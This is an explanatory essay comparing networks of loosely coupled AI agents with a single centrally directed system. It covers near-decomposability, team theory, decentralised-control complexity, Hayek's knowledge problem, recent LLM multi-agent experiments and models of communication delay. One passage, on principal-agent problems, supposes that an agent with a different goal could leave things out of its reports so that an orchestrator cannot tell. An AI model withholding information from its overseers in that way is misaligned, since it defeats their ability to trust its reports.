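# Networks of loosely coupled AI agents compared with a single centrally goal-directed system

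## How does a loosely coupled network of agents differ from a single goal-directed system?

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Most agents today combine a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and respond to text) with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. The agent works in a loop. It reads its memory, picks an action, adds the result to its memory and repeats.

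A developer with a large task can give it to a single agent, which may direct others, or to several agents that each decide for themselves and exchange only limited messages. People faced much the same choice in armies, firms and economies long before there were computers, and much of the theory comes from those settings. The choice raises a practical question about when each design works better, and a philosophical one about what agents without a common director might come to care about.

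### What "central" can mean

A system can be central in at least three ways. It may gather its information in one place, make its decisions in one place, or have all its parts serve one goal. These don't always go together, though they do in a chess program, which holds the whole position in one memory, uses one procedure to pick the move, and has every part working towards winning.

A common goal, central decisions and central information do not always occur together. A mountain rescue team looking for a lost walker has one goal but many deciders. Each searcher chooses a route based on what he or she can see, and the base hears only a fraction of it by radio. A market has neither a common goal nor a common decider, since buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and each accepts or refuses on their own account. Its information can still be central, as when a stock exchange gathers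 all bids and offers in a single order book. In a court, one judge hears all the evidence and gives one ruling, but the parties want opposite things. When a general commands from a map far behind the front, the goal and the decisions are central, but most of the information stays with the scouts.

In a fully centralised system, a single decision-maker holds the goal, gathers the information and directs the parts. In a decentralised network, each agent makes decisions using its own information, and no agent directs all the others. The agents may or may not share a goal. If they share one and differ only in what they know, decision theorists call them a team. If each has its own goal, the network is closer to a market and may not pursue anything as a whole. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a system of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function,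 that is, any one scale of value for outcomes. Arguments about networks often conflate these two cases. For example, evidence that several searchers find a lost walker sooner than one does not show how agents with different goals would perform.

### Loose coupling

"Loosely coupled" describes how strongly and quickly the parts of a system affect one another. In the classic account, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon describes an imaginary building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that hardly insulate at all divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature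 is nearly uniform throughout the building.

Heat flow in the building can be described by a table of numbers, in which r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This rate is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small but above zero if the wall of a room separates them. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. Simon called a system of this kind nearly decomposable. Its parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

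Simon thought organisations mostly have this structure. Two employees in the same department generally deal with each other more than two in different departments do, and the boundaries between departments act like the walls between rooms. He thought this was partly because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, and so can deal closely with only a few others.

Another of his examples shows why near-independence is useful. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one and will need about five hundred. Ten burglars could also take a dial each. This works only because the click shows that one dial is right whatever the state of the others. Many real tasks have no such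 signal, so how closely a task resembles the faulty safe matters a good deal when comparing networks of AI agents with a single system.

The organisation theorist Karl Weick brought the idea into the study of organisations in a 1976 article about schools, where the principal's office and the counsellor's office, for example, are somewhat attached but each keeps its own identity. In *Loose Coupling*, Weick (1988) explained that "loose" stands for autonomy and "coupling" for interdependence, and that the phrase was meant to convey both. He suggested that an organisation can be both tight and loose all the time, on different dimensions, whereas theorists had tended to classify organisations as one or the other, or to suppose that they start loose and tighten as they grow. A school might hold its teachers to a strict timetable but leave them almost alone in how they teach. Weick also listed possible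 benefits of loose ties, including adaptation to local conditions and innovation, but said the idea had produced more discussion than research. Simon's version is more usable for comparing AI systems, because one can in principle measure how often and how strongly two agents affect each other.

Agents are loosely coupled when they affect one another through limited messages or a shared medium and each can carry on for a while alone. Such a system can still have a centre. A company with a chief executive can be nearly decomposable, and Simon's most obvious social example was the formal organisation with its lines of authority. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase may have no leader, but they are tightly coupled because each step one takes immediately constrains the other. For this comparison, a loosely coupled network has weak, slow links between its agents and nobody in charge of them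 all.

### Five ways to arrange agents

Experiments with language-model agents need more precise terms than "network" and "centre". Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements that differ in who sends messages to whom and who directs the work. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a shorter account of the same project, mention financial analysis as a task that several agents can divide, with separate agents studying a company's revenue, costs and market position. The five arrangements would handle this task as follows.

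A single agent takes the three topics in turn and keeps everything in one running record. It is still a single agent if it uses tools or reviews its own work, because it makes all its decisions in one loop. Independent agents take one topic each and do not communicate, and an aggregator combines their results at the end. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator only joined the outputs, without voting on or comparing them, so any benefit had to come from working in parallel. Orchestrated agents work under an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts, reads the agents' results over several rounds and combines them. Peer-to-peer agents send their findings directly to each other and debate them over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid keeps the orchestrator but lets the agents under it exchange some messages with each other.

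| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Who directs the work | Calls to the language model (leading term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent itself | k |
| Independent agents | Each agent with the aggregator, at the end | Nobody, once work has begun | n × k |
| Orchestrated agents | The orchestrator with each agent | The orchestrator | r × n × k |
| Peer-to-peer agents | Every agent with every other | All of them jointly, through debate | d × n × k |
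| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each agent, and some agents with each other | The orchestrator, with some adjustment among the agents | r × n × k, plus the peer rounds |

In the table, k is the maximum number of steps per agent, n the number of agents, r the number of orchestrator rounds and d the number of debate rounds. If k is fixed, every multi-agent arrangement uses more computation than the single agent. A fair test therefore has to give the single agent more steps or each agent in the group fewer, as Kim and colleagues did.

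They also distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of the agents' actions. An orchestrator coordinates when it splits up the task and monitors progress, and it communicates when it receives the findings. The two are hard to separate among peers, since peer agents use the same debate to share information and decide what to do next.

Kim and colleagues call the orchestrated arrangement "centralized" and the peer-to-peer one "decentralized", but neither label fits all three senses of "central". An orchestrator, much like the general with his map, directs the work without having all the information. Each agent under it chooses its own searches, reads its own results, and must then compress what it has learned into a message. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the single agent's "unified memory stream", in which every step of reasoning has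 access to everything before it, until the record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in and the software cuts it short. By that standard, only the single agent is central in both information and decisions.

The peer-to-peer arrangement has no centre, but it is not loosely coupled. Every agent can message every other, so ten agents have forty-five channels, whereas an orchestrator with ten agents under it has ten. A table of those links in Simon's manner would show no blocks. The independent agents are the most loosely coupled of the five, with no contact until the work is over. Most networks that people have in mind when they praise loose coupling lie somewhere between these two.

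In all five arrangements, the agents work on one task set by the experimenter, which makes them teams in the decision-theoretic sense. We can learn a good deal from such experiments about scattered information and decisions, but very little about agents with goals of their own.

### Desires, motives and helpful behaviour

Describing agents with goals of their own requires a few terms from philosophy. Practical cognition is the thinking an agent uses to work out what to do, rather than what to believe. It includes deciding to take an umbrella, but not judging that it will rain.

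A common model treats practical cognition as a chain. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) describes practical reasoning as a process in which a desire and a belief together cause a new desire. In his example, he wants an espresso and believes that a certain café is the best place to get one, so he forms a desire to go there. He believes that the best way there starts with the lift to the street, so he forms a desire to take the lift, and then a desire to press the button for the ground floor. That last desire moves his hand directly, which ends the chain. Stich grants that one belief and one desire per step is a simplification, since several of each often work together.

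The desires that such a chain produces or sustains are instrumental, meaning that the agent wants one thing as a means to another. An ultimate desire, or final goal, is a desire for something for its own sake. Some desires must be ultimate, or the chain would run in a circle or go back forever. A desire that began as a means but has outlived the belief that produced it is harder to classify. If we classify it by its origin, it always remains instrumental. Stich is inclined to go by the person's current beliefs instead, and to count the desire as ultimate if she no longer thinks that satisfying it will lead to anything else she wants. This model defines a desire by its role in the chain, so the distinction also applies to software in which stored goals, together with information about the world, produce subgoals and finally actions, whether or not that software feels anything.

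A non-selfish motive is an ultimate desire that concerns the good or the goals of others. This is slightly wider than what Stich calls psychological altruism, which requires an ultimate desire for the well-being of others. The difference matters for AI agents because it is unclear whether a language model has any well-being. It is usually clear enough what task the model is trying to complete, though, and another agent could want it to succeed.

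Helpful behaviour does not show that an agent has a non-selfish motive. An agent might pass a useful file to another because its instructions require it, because it expects a file in return, or because it wants the other agent to succeed and has no further aim. Only the last motive is non-selfish, but the message log would be the same in all three cases. An agent can also want the best for another and fail to help because it lacks information.

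Biologists use "altruism" in a different sense. On Stich's definition, behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the organism's own inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes in future generations) and raises that of another organism. Some authors prefer to count descendants. Both measures concern reproduction, so an organism doesn't need a mind to be altruistic, and a petunia could in principle qualify. A mother who wants her child's good for its own sake has a non-selfish motive, but her care is not altruistic in the biologist's sense, because it probably increases the number of copies of her genes in later generations.

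### Two questions and their connection

The practical question is when a network can outperform a central controller, given that messages arrive late and coordination uses time, computation and information. The philosophical question is whether agents without a common director could develop non-selfish motives that nobody built in, as a by-product of their practical cognition.

Agents with separate goals can cooperate, but each has to find out what the others want, agree on terms with them and check that they keep to the terms. An agent also can't trust every message, because the sender may have a reason to mislead it, as the seller of a used car has a reason to keep quiet about its faults. If some of an agent's ultimate desires include the success of the others, it has less to gain by misleading them and they have less reason to check, so part of this work becomes unnecessary. Non-selfish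 motives, if they arose, would therefore reduce the work of running a network of separate agents and shift the point at which it outperforms a centrally directed system.

How large the shift would be is a separate question. Agents that care about each other can still disagree, as when two friends each insist that the other take the last seat. Good will also does not make messages arrive sooner or carry more information. Every member of a rescue team wants to find the missing walker, but they may still search the same gully twice if the radio fails.

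## If information moved freely, could a network ever beat a centre?

Suppose every agent in a network could send everything it learned to one place, instantly and without using any resources. A centre there could imitate the network by working out what each agent would have done with its own information and ordering exactly that. The centre's best plan is therefore at least as good as the network's. It may be better, because the centre can also make one agent's action depend on what another agent has seen.

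The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave this argument an exact form in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), which built on Radner's article *Team Decision Problems* (1962). In their model, the members of a team share a single payoff u, which depends on their actions and on the state of the world x. Member i observes only a signal y<sub>i</sub> and follows a rule α<sub>i</sub> that turns the signal into an action. Without messages, the best average payoff the team can get is the maximum, over all such rules, of

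E[u(α<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>), …, α<sub>n</sub>(y<sub>n</sub>), x)].

A centre that receives every signal can base each action on all of them, so it maximises

E[u(α<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub>), …, α<sub>n</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub>), x)].

The centre can use any set of rules the network can, because a rule may ignore some of the signals. Adding options can't lower the best achievable result, so the centre can always do at least as well as the network. The difference between their best results is the value of pooling the information, and it is the most a team should give up in order to communicate.

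### A game with two coins

Two agents each see the result of a fair coin toss that the other can't see. They win only if each correctly names the other's result. A centre that sees both results always wins. If the agents guess independently, each is right half the time, so they win a quarter of the time.

They can do better by agreeing beforehand that each will answer with the result of its own coin. They then win whenever the coins match, which is half the time. Each agent is still right only half the time, but the two are now always right or wrong together. No rule without messages can beat this, because an agent's answer is independent of the coin it has to name, so it can't be right more than half the time.

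If both agents send one bit ("heads" or "tails"), the win rate returns to 100%. If only one does, the receiver knows what to say but the sender still has to guess, so they win half the time, no better than with the agreed rule alone. The value of a message can therefore depend on whether another message gets through, which makes it hard to decide which channels are worth having by considering them one at a time.

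### Finding the best plan

In the coin game, each agent has only four possible rules without messages: always say heads, always say tails, name its own coin, or name the opposite. That makes sixteen pairs of rules, and anyone can check them all. In a longer task, where an agent acts for five steps with two possible actions at each step and two possible observations between steps, it can face 31 different situations. A rule must specify an action for each, so each agent has 2<sup>31</sup>, or about two billion, possible rules, and two agents have more than four billion billion pairs.

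Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this growth isn't just the result of a clumsy method. They showed that finding the best joint plan for a team that acts over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The corresponding problem for one agent with partial information is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time at worst, whereas the best known methods for NEXP-complete problems can take doubly exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that no fast method solves every case of an NEXP-complete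 problem, but they only suspect the same of PSPACE-complete problems.

The difference arises because a single agent can summarise its history as a probability for each possible state of the world, and then choose the best next action given those probabilities. An agent in a network must also consider what the others may have seen, because that affects what they will do. Each agent's best rule for choosing actions depends on the others' rules, so the rules have to be worked out together.

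In practice, designers of large networks don't compute the best joint plan. They use rules of thumb, train the agents together, or divide the task so that the agents need little from each other, as when each of Simon's burglars works on one dial of a safe and hears a click when it is set correctly. Such a network therefore often performs worse than it could, even with its information scattered among the agents.

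Planning is still hard for the centre. Large PSPACE-complete problems are already impractical to solve, and a centre that directs ten agents with four possible actions each must choose among more than a million combinations of orders at every step. These complexity results also describe the worst case, and many real tasks are easier. But if the agents could share all their observations instantly and freely, their problem would become the single-agent one, which would remove the extra difficulty of planning as well as the loss of information.

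### Dominance for language-model agents

Two papers from 2026 apply the argument for the centre to language models. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a multi-agent system as a network of decision-makers that pass messages forward until the last one chooses an action A. Let Y be the correct answer and ℓ the loss from a wrong or poor action. Let E be all the information that enters from outside, including the shared prompt and documents as well as any tool results that only one agent receives. They proved that

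E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(E; ℓ),

where the left side is the network's average loss and V(E; ℓ) is the lowest average loss that anyone who sees all of E can achieve. An ideal central decision-maker achieves it (or comes as close as one likes) by updating its probabilities with Bayes's rule and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

The theorem assumes that the outside information is fixed. A planner, a worker and a critic that all read the same documents only rework the information in them. An agent that queries a database or runs a test adds new information, and a network with that agent may well beat a centre that never gets the result. If the centre has the result too, it again does at least as well as the network.

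Ao and colleagues also calculated what the messages cost. Suppose the last agent reports a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If H is the original evidence and M the message the agent receives, the extra loss from seeing only M is

I(Y; H | M),

which is the amount that H would still reveal about the answer to someone who had already read M. It is zero if the message keeps everything relevant to the answer, however short the message is. In a relay, the losses at each handover add up.

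To illustrate this, they gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. A single central agent got 90.7% right. Relays of two and three agents got 41.2% and 43.5%, and a relay of five got 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A three-agent relay that worked with probabilities for the answers got 75.2%.

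The theorem rules out a gain from relaying but doesn't imply losses this large. A multiple-choice question is short enough to forward whole, so better messages could have avoided most of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that language models can be poor at deciding what to pass on, but weaker evidence of how much a well-designed network would lose.

Ao and colleagues also ran a smaller test of reviewers. A planner drew up eight service assignments from short reports and got five right. A fresh reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could request the full records got all eight. Eight cases are very few, but the researchers also calculated the lowest error rate that the reports allowed. The planner and the first reviewer had both reached it, so more thought about the same reports could not have helped.

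### Tests with equal amounts of thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Whatever one does to a piece of evidence, the result can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence did. Let C be everything in a single agent's context (the text it has available, including its earlier reasoning), and let M be the messages that a multi-agent system makes from C. Then

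I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It follows that the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M. The proof is the imitation argument again, since an agent with C could write the message itself and then answer from that.

The experiments used multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue. The models came from three families: Qwen3, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use all its tokens in one go, while the multi-agent systems had to divide theirs among their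 agents.

The table gives average accuracy, across all models and both question sets, for the single agent and three of the five multi-agent arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the roles arrangement, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work in parallel. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.

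| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at every token limit except the lowest, 100. Tran and Kiela discount the results at that limit because the models hardly reasoned there. The systems also did not always use the same number of tokens under the same limit. At the 100-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was about 300 thinking tokens for the sequential system and 84 for the single agent.

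At the highest limits, the single agent's lead over debate and roles shrank to less than one percentage point. But the single agent used much less computation, because it usually stopped well short of the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, for example, Qwen3 used about 1,460 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 4,470 in debate.

The main exception above 100 tokens was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, which beat the plain single agent at every limit. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%, but the debaters reported using three times as many thinking tokens. When the researchers asked the single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering, it reached 45.5%. Some of debate's advantage therefore seems to come from making the model think longer, which doesn't require a second agent.

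With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two designs tended to fail for different reasons. Only the single agent was right on 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, often because the sequential agents had drifted from the question. Only the sequential agents were right on another 72, usually because the single agent had considered too few possibilities.

These experiments don't test the inequality very directly. Every worker in the sequential system received the original question along with the earlier results, and the prompts contained no other evidence, so an ideal reasoner in any position could have started again and lost nothing. The handovers could still lose reasoning that an earlier worker had done, and a real model with a limited budget can't always redo it. Tran and Kiela also instructed the agent that combined the results not to solve the question itself. The experiments are therefore best read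 as measuring how much performance is lost when a line of reasoning is split among several agents, which the inequality alone doesn't determine.

A sequential system of agents can also beat a single agent when the reasoning text of both is damaged. Tran and Kiela had Qwen3 reason about the MuSiQue questions, damaged the text of its reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged text. They did the same to the agents in the sequential system. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead, by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the sequential system was ahead, by 22.5% to 20.0%. Blanking out 70% of the tokens also put the sequential system ahead, but by only about one point. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead at the highest level of damage.

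This reversal is consistent with the inequality, because a message made from C can't contain more information than C but can contain more than a badly damaged version of C. The test covered only one fairly small model, and ordinary agents don't have random words in 70% of their notes. Still, it shows that a model can have information in its context without being able to use it.

### What the argument assumes

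The imitation argument needs four assumptions about the centre and its agents:

- Messages are free and instant, so that gathering information costs nothing and the centre never acts on old news.
- The centre has unlimited capacity to take in what it receives and compute a plan from it.
- The agents report honestly.
- The agents can put what they know into messages.

If all four conditions hold, a network can match a centre, as it does in the coin game with two messages, but it can't do better. A network that outperforms a real centre must be benefiting from the failure of at least one condition.

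The 2026 results rely heavily on the assumption that the centre has unlimited capacity. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) point out that the single agent in Tran and Kiela's theorem makes full use of its context however long it grows, and that Ao and colleagues put no capacity limit on their centre. They attribute much of the disagreement about multi-agent systems to such assumptions, since researchers who find large gains from networks often study tasks where one agent's record becomes too long to use well.

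Honesty matters because an orchestrator usually sees only what its agents choose to send. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares the orchestrator to what economists call a principal, someone who delegates work to people who know things the principal doesn't. An agent with a different goal could leave something out, and the orchestrator might not be able to tell from the output.

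### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the assumption that people can send what they know to a centre. The debate at the time was about whether a central board could plan an economy. Hayek granted that finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic for someone who had all the relevant information, but he objected that nobody ever does. Much of what matters is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. He argued that statistics can't convey this kind of knowledge because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

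That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. In the terms of Ao and colleagues, a price is a very short message that can keep much of what the receiver needs for their decision.

The economist Oskar Lange, who defended central planning, had already offered a way around the problem in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). The planning board would announce prices and let the managers of state firms decide what to produce, then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. This way, it wouldn't have to collect everyone's knowledge. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he added that a computer could now solve the equations directly.

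Lange concedes a lot in his first reply, because the managers decide using their own information and the board sends them much the same short messages as a market would. In his second reply he addresses the calculation, which Hayek had not regarded as the main difficulty, but a computer still can't plan with information that nobody has entered.

Far more information now gets entered, which gives a planner today a better answer. A shipping line can track its containers and fill empty space from a central booking system. The shipper's knowledge was hard to collect in 1945, but he could have put it into words. A mechanic who can hear that an engine is about to fail is a harder case because she may be unable to explain how she knows. The centre can still ask her whether to replace the engine and act on her answer, but only if it knows to ask.

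The assumption that information moves freely is more plausible for language-model agents than for people. An agent's record is mostly text, which software can copy exactly, and a second copy of the same model given the full record is in nearly the same position as the first. Agents built on different models are less alike, because each model has abilities that its record doesn't contain. But the agents in the relays described above didn't forward the whole question, even though they could have. For language-model agents, Hayek's problem is mostly one of volume and time. The combined records may be more than a centre can use, and some information may arrive too late to be useful, such as news of an empty hold after the ship has left.

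## How does communication delay change the comparison?

Late news is still useful if conditions change slowly. A dispatcher who hears about a flooded road an hour late can still send the lorries another way, because the road is probably still flooded. News of a traffic jam is much less useful after an hour. A centre therefore loses more through delay when messages take longer or conditions change faster.

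### A model of stale news

The numbers in this illustrative model don't come from any real system. Suppose several crews are fighting a wildfire, each on its own hillside, and each has to keep adjusting to changing conditions. Let x<sub>t</sub> be how far the conditions that matter to one crew differ from normal at step t, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each value is r times the previous one plus some fresh randomness, so the correlation between values d steps apart is r<sup>d</sup>.

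A centre whose news is d steps old knows only x<sub>t−d</sub>. Its best guess about the present is r<sup>d</sup>x<sub>t−d</sub>, which is the old report shrunk towards normal. The expected squared error of that guess is

E[(x<sub>t</sub> − r<sup>d</sup>x<sub>t−d</sub>)<sup>2</sup>] = 1 − 2r<sup>2d</sup> + r<sup>2d</sup> = 1 − r<sup>2d</sup>.

The error is 0 without delay and approaches 1 as the delay grows. It never exceeds 1, because a centre whose information is too old to be useful can always order whatever suits normal conditions.

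Crews that decide for themselves see their own hillsides without delay, but they lose a fixed amount c because they don't coordinate. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the centre's error is 0.19 with a delay of one step, 0.34 with two, 0.47 with three and 0.57 with four. The centre therefore does better than the network until the delay reaches four steps.

In general, the network wins when 1 − r<sup>2d</sup> > c, or r<sup>2d</sup> < 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by 2 ln r, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

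d > ln(1 − c) / (2 ln r).

With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.29. The table gives the shortest delay, in whole steps, at which the network outperforms the central system for other values of r and c.

| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r = 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| r = 0.99 | 12 | 35 | 81 |

If r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, conditions change about a tenth as fast, so the centre can tolerate roughly ten times the delay. If c is 1 or more, the network never outperforms the centre, however late the centre's information is.

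The loss c can be large for language-model agents. *DPBench* (2026) tested groups of five agents that had to pick up shared resources at the same moment without exchanging messages. In 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents deadlocked, meaning each held something another needed and none could proceed. But two long-known rules prevent deadlock without messages during the task. Either all agents pick up resources in the same fixed order, or one agent reverses its order. Agents can therefore reduce c by agreeing on a rule beforehand, and delay can't make such a rule out of date.

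### Combining local news with late news

Both arrangements in the model waste information, because the centre doesn't use what a crew can see now and the crews don't use what the others saw a few steps ago. In 1971, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed an arrangement that uses both kinds of information, now called delayed sharing. Each agent acts on all its own observations so far and on everyone's observations and actions from at least a fixed number of steps ago.

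If the agents use the best possible rules, delayed sharing can't do worse than either of the pure arrangements, because a rule may ignore some of its inputs. A centre with free information dominates for the same reason. Agents that all ignore the shared news act as a pure network. They can also reproduce the centre's plan by ignoring their own recent observations and working out what a centre with the shared record would have ordered. They all have the same record, so they can all arrive at the same plan. This assumes that sharing the news takes no longer than sending it to a centre and getting orders back.

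The wildfire model can show how large the benefit might be. Suppose that a share c of the variance in the conditions that matter to a crew comes from other hillsides, and the rest from its own. If y is the crew's local conditions and z the conditions elsewhere, then

x = √(1 − c) y + √c z,

where y and z are independent, each has variance 1, and each has correlation r from one step to the next. A crew on its own knows y but not z, so its error is c. The centre has both, but d steps late, so its error is 1 − r<sup>2d</sup> as before. With delayed sharing, the crew knows y exactly and z d steps late, so its error is c(1 − r<sup>2d</sup>). This is the product of the other two errors, and it is smaller than either when both lie between 0 and 1.

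| Delay in steps | Centre | Network | Delayed sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

This is an easy case because a crew's best action depends on conditions but not on what the other crews do. When two people carry a sofa, each person's best action also depends on what the other does. If one of them suddenly reacts to something only he can see, they may drop it. The best rule might require him to ignore some of what he sees so that his partner can predict his movements.

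Agents that don't use the best rules can also do worse with late news than with none. Suppose a crew treats an old report as if it described the present, without shrinking it towards normal. The error in its picture of the other hillsides is then 2(1 − r<sup>d</sup>) instead of 1 − r<sup>2d</sup>. With r = 0.9, this exceeds 1, the error from ignoring the reports, once the delay reaches seven steps. *CoDe* (2025), a study of agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error, reports that late messages can mislead such agents enough to make them perform worse than without communication. Its method therefore uses the age of each message. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) tests a method that doesn't receive the ages, in games where each message takes between one and five steps to arrive.

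### Orders and prescriptions

Finding the best rules for agents that share information after a delay was harder than Witsenhausen had thought. He claimed without proof that the agents could replace their growing shared record with a set of probabilities about the state of the world at the time of the latest shared information. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, recount that Varaiya and Walrand later proved this claim for a delay of one step and showed that it fails for longer delays.

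With a one-step delay, each agent knows all the others' past actions when it acts. With a longer delay, it doesn't know their most recent actions and has to infer them from the rules the others follow. Each agent therefore has to keep track of the others' recent rules as well as the probabilities. Nayyar and colleagues proved that an agent can stop tracking a rule once the actions it produced have become shared knowledge.

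Their proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared, late information. The coordinator issues what they call prescriptions, rather than orders such as "withdraw to the road". A prescription tells an agent what to do for each thing it might see, such as "hold the ridge, but withdraw to the road if the wind turns north". They proved that for any rules the agents could follow, the coordinator has a plan that performs equally well on average, and vice versa. Since the coordinator uses only information that all the agents have, each agent can work out its own prescription, and no real coordinator is needed.

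This also makes the search for the best rules easier. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives an example with two agents that each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each agent faces four possible situations and so has 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules to check. The coordinator can consider the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, an agent has only two private situations and so four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs to check per value and 32 in total.

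The result shows that much of the network's advantage under delay comes from letting agents respond to what they see, which a central planner can also do. A general who tells his officers in advance what to do in each situation they might find themselves in is hurt much less by slow messengers than one who sends an order for each move. But the planner has to anticipate those situations. The number of possible prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of things an agent might see, so a real planner can cover only some situations. In the others, the agent needs to understand the goal well enough to decide for itself.

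### Delay inside the centre

A centre would still be slow if messages reached it instantly, because combining them takes time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm's managers as processors of limited capacity. He measured the firm's efficiency by the number of processors it needs and the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

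The simplest task of this kind is adding up numbers. A single manager with 1,000 sales reports has to do 999 additions one after another. With enough managers, each pair of numbers can be added at the same time, so 1,000 numbers become 500 after the first round, then 250, and the total is ready after ten rounds. In general, n reports take log<sub>2</sub> n rounds, rounded up. Hiring more managers can't reduce this, because the later additions need the results of the earlier ones.

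*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) calls a more general version of this limit the "iron law of delay". If combining two pieces of information takes one period, a decision can use at most one piece of data from the last period, two from the last two periods, four from the last three and eight from the last four. A firm with a hundred markets can't use the latest figures from all of them in one decision, because fresh data about one market crowd out fresh data about the others.

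In another example, merging firms creates the delay. Suppose n firms each choose the better of two projects, and an administrator can compare two projects in one period. With one administrator per firm, all the firms finish choosing after one period, however many there are. A merged firm that selects the best n of all 2n projects may choose better ones, but its comparisons depend on one another, and the selection takes more than log<sub>2</sub> n periods.

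This kind of delay grows only logarithmically with the number of crews, so it is often small. Suppose that the centre in the wildfire model receives messages instantly but has to combine reports from all n crews in rounds of one step each. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the centre does worse than the network once the delay reaches four steps, which happens with nine crews. With r = 0.99, the delay has to reach 35 steps, which would take more than 17 billion crews. Both results assume that the centre has as many processors as it can use. A centre that reads its reports one by one needs a number of steps proportional to n, so it would start doing worse than the network much sooner as n grows.

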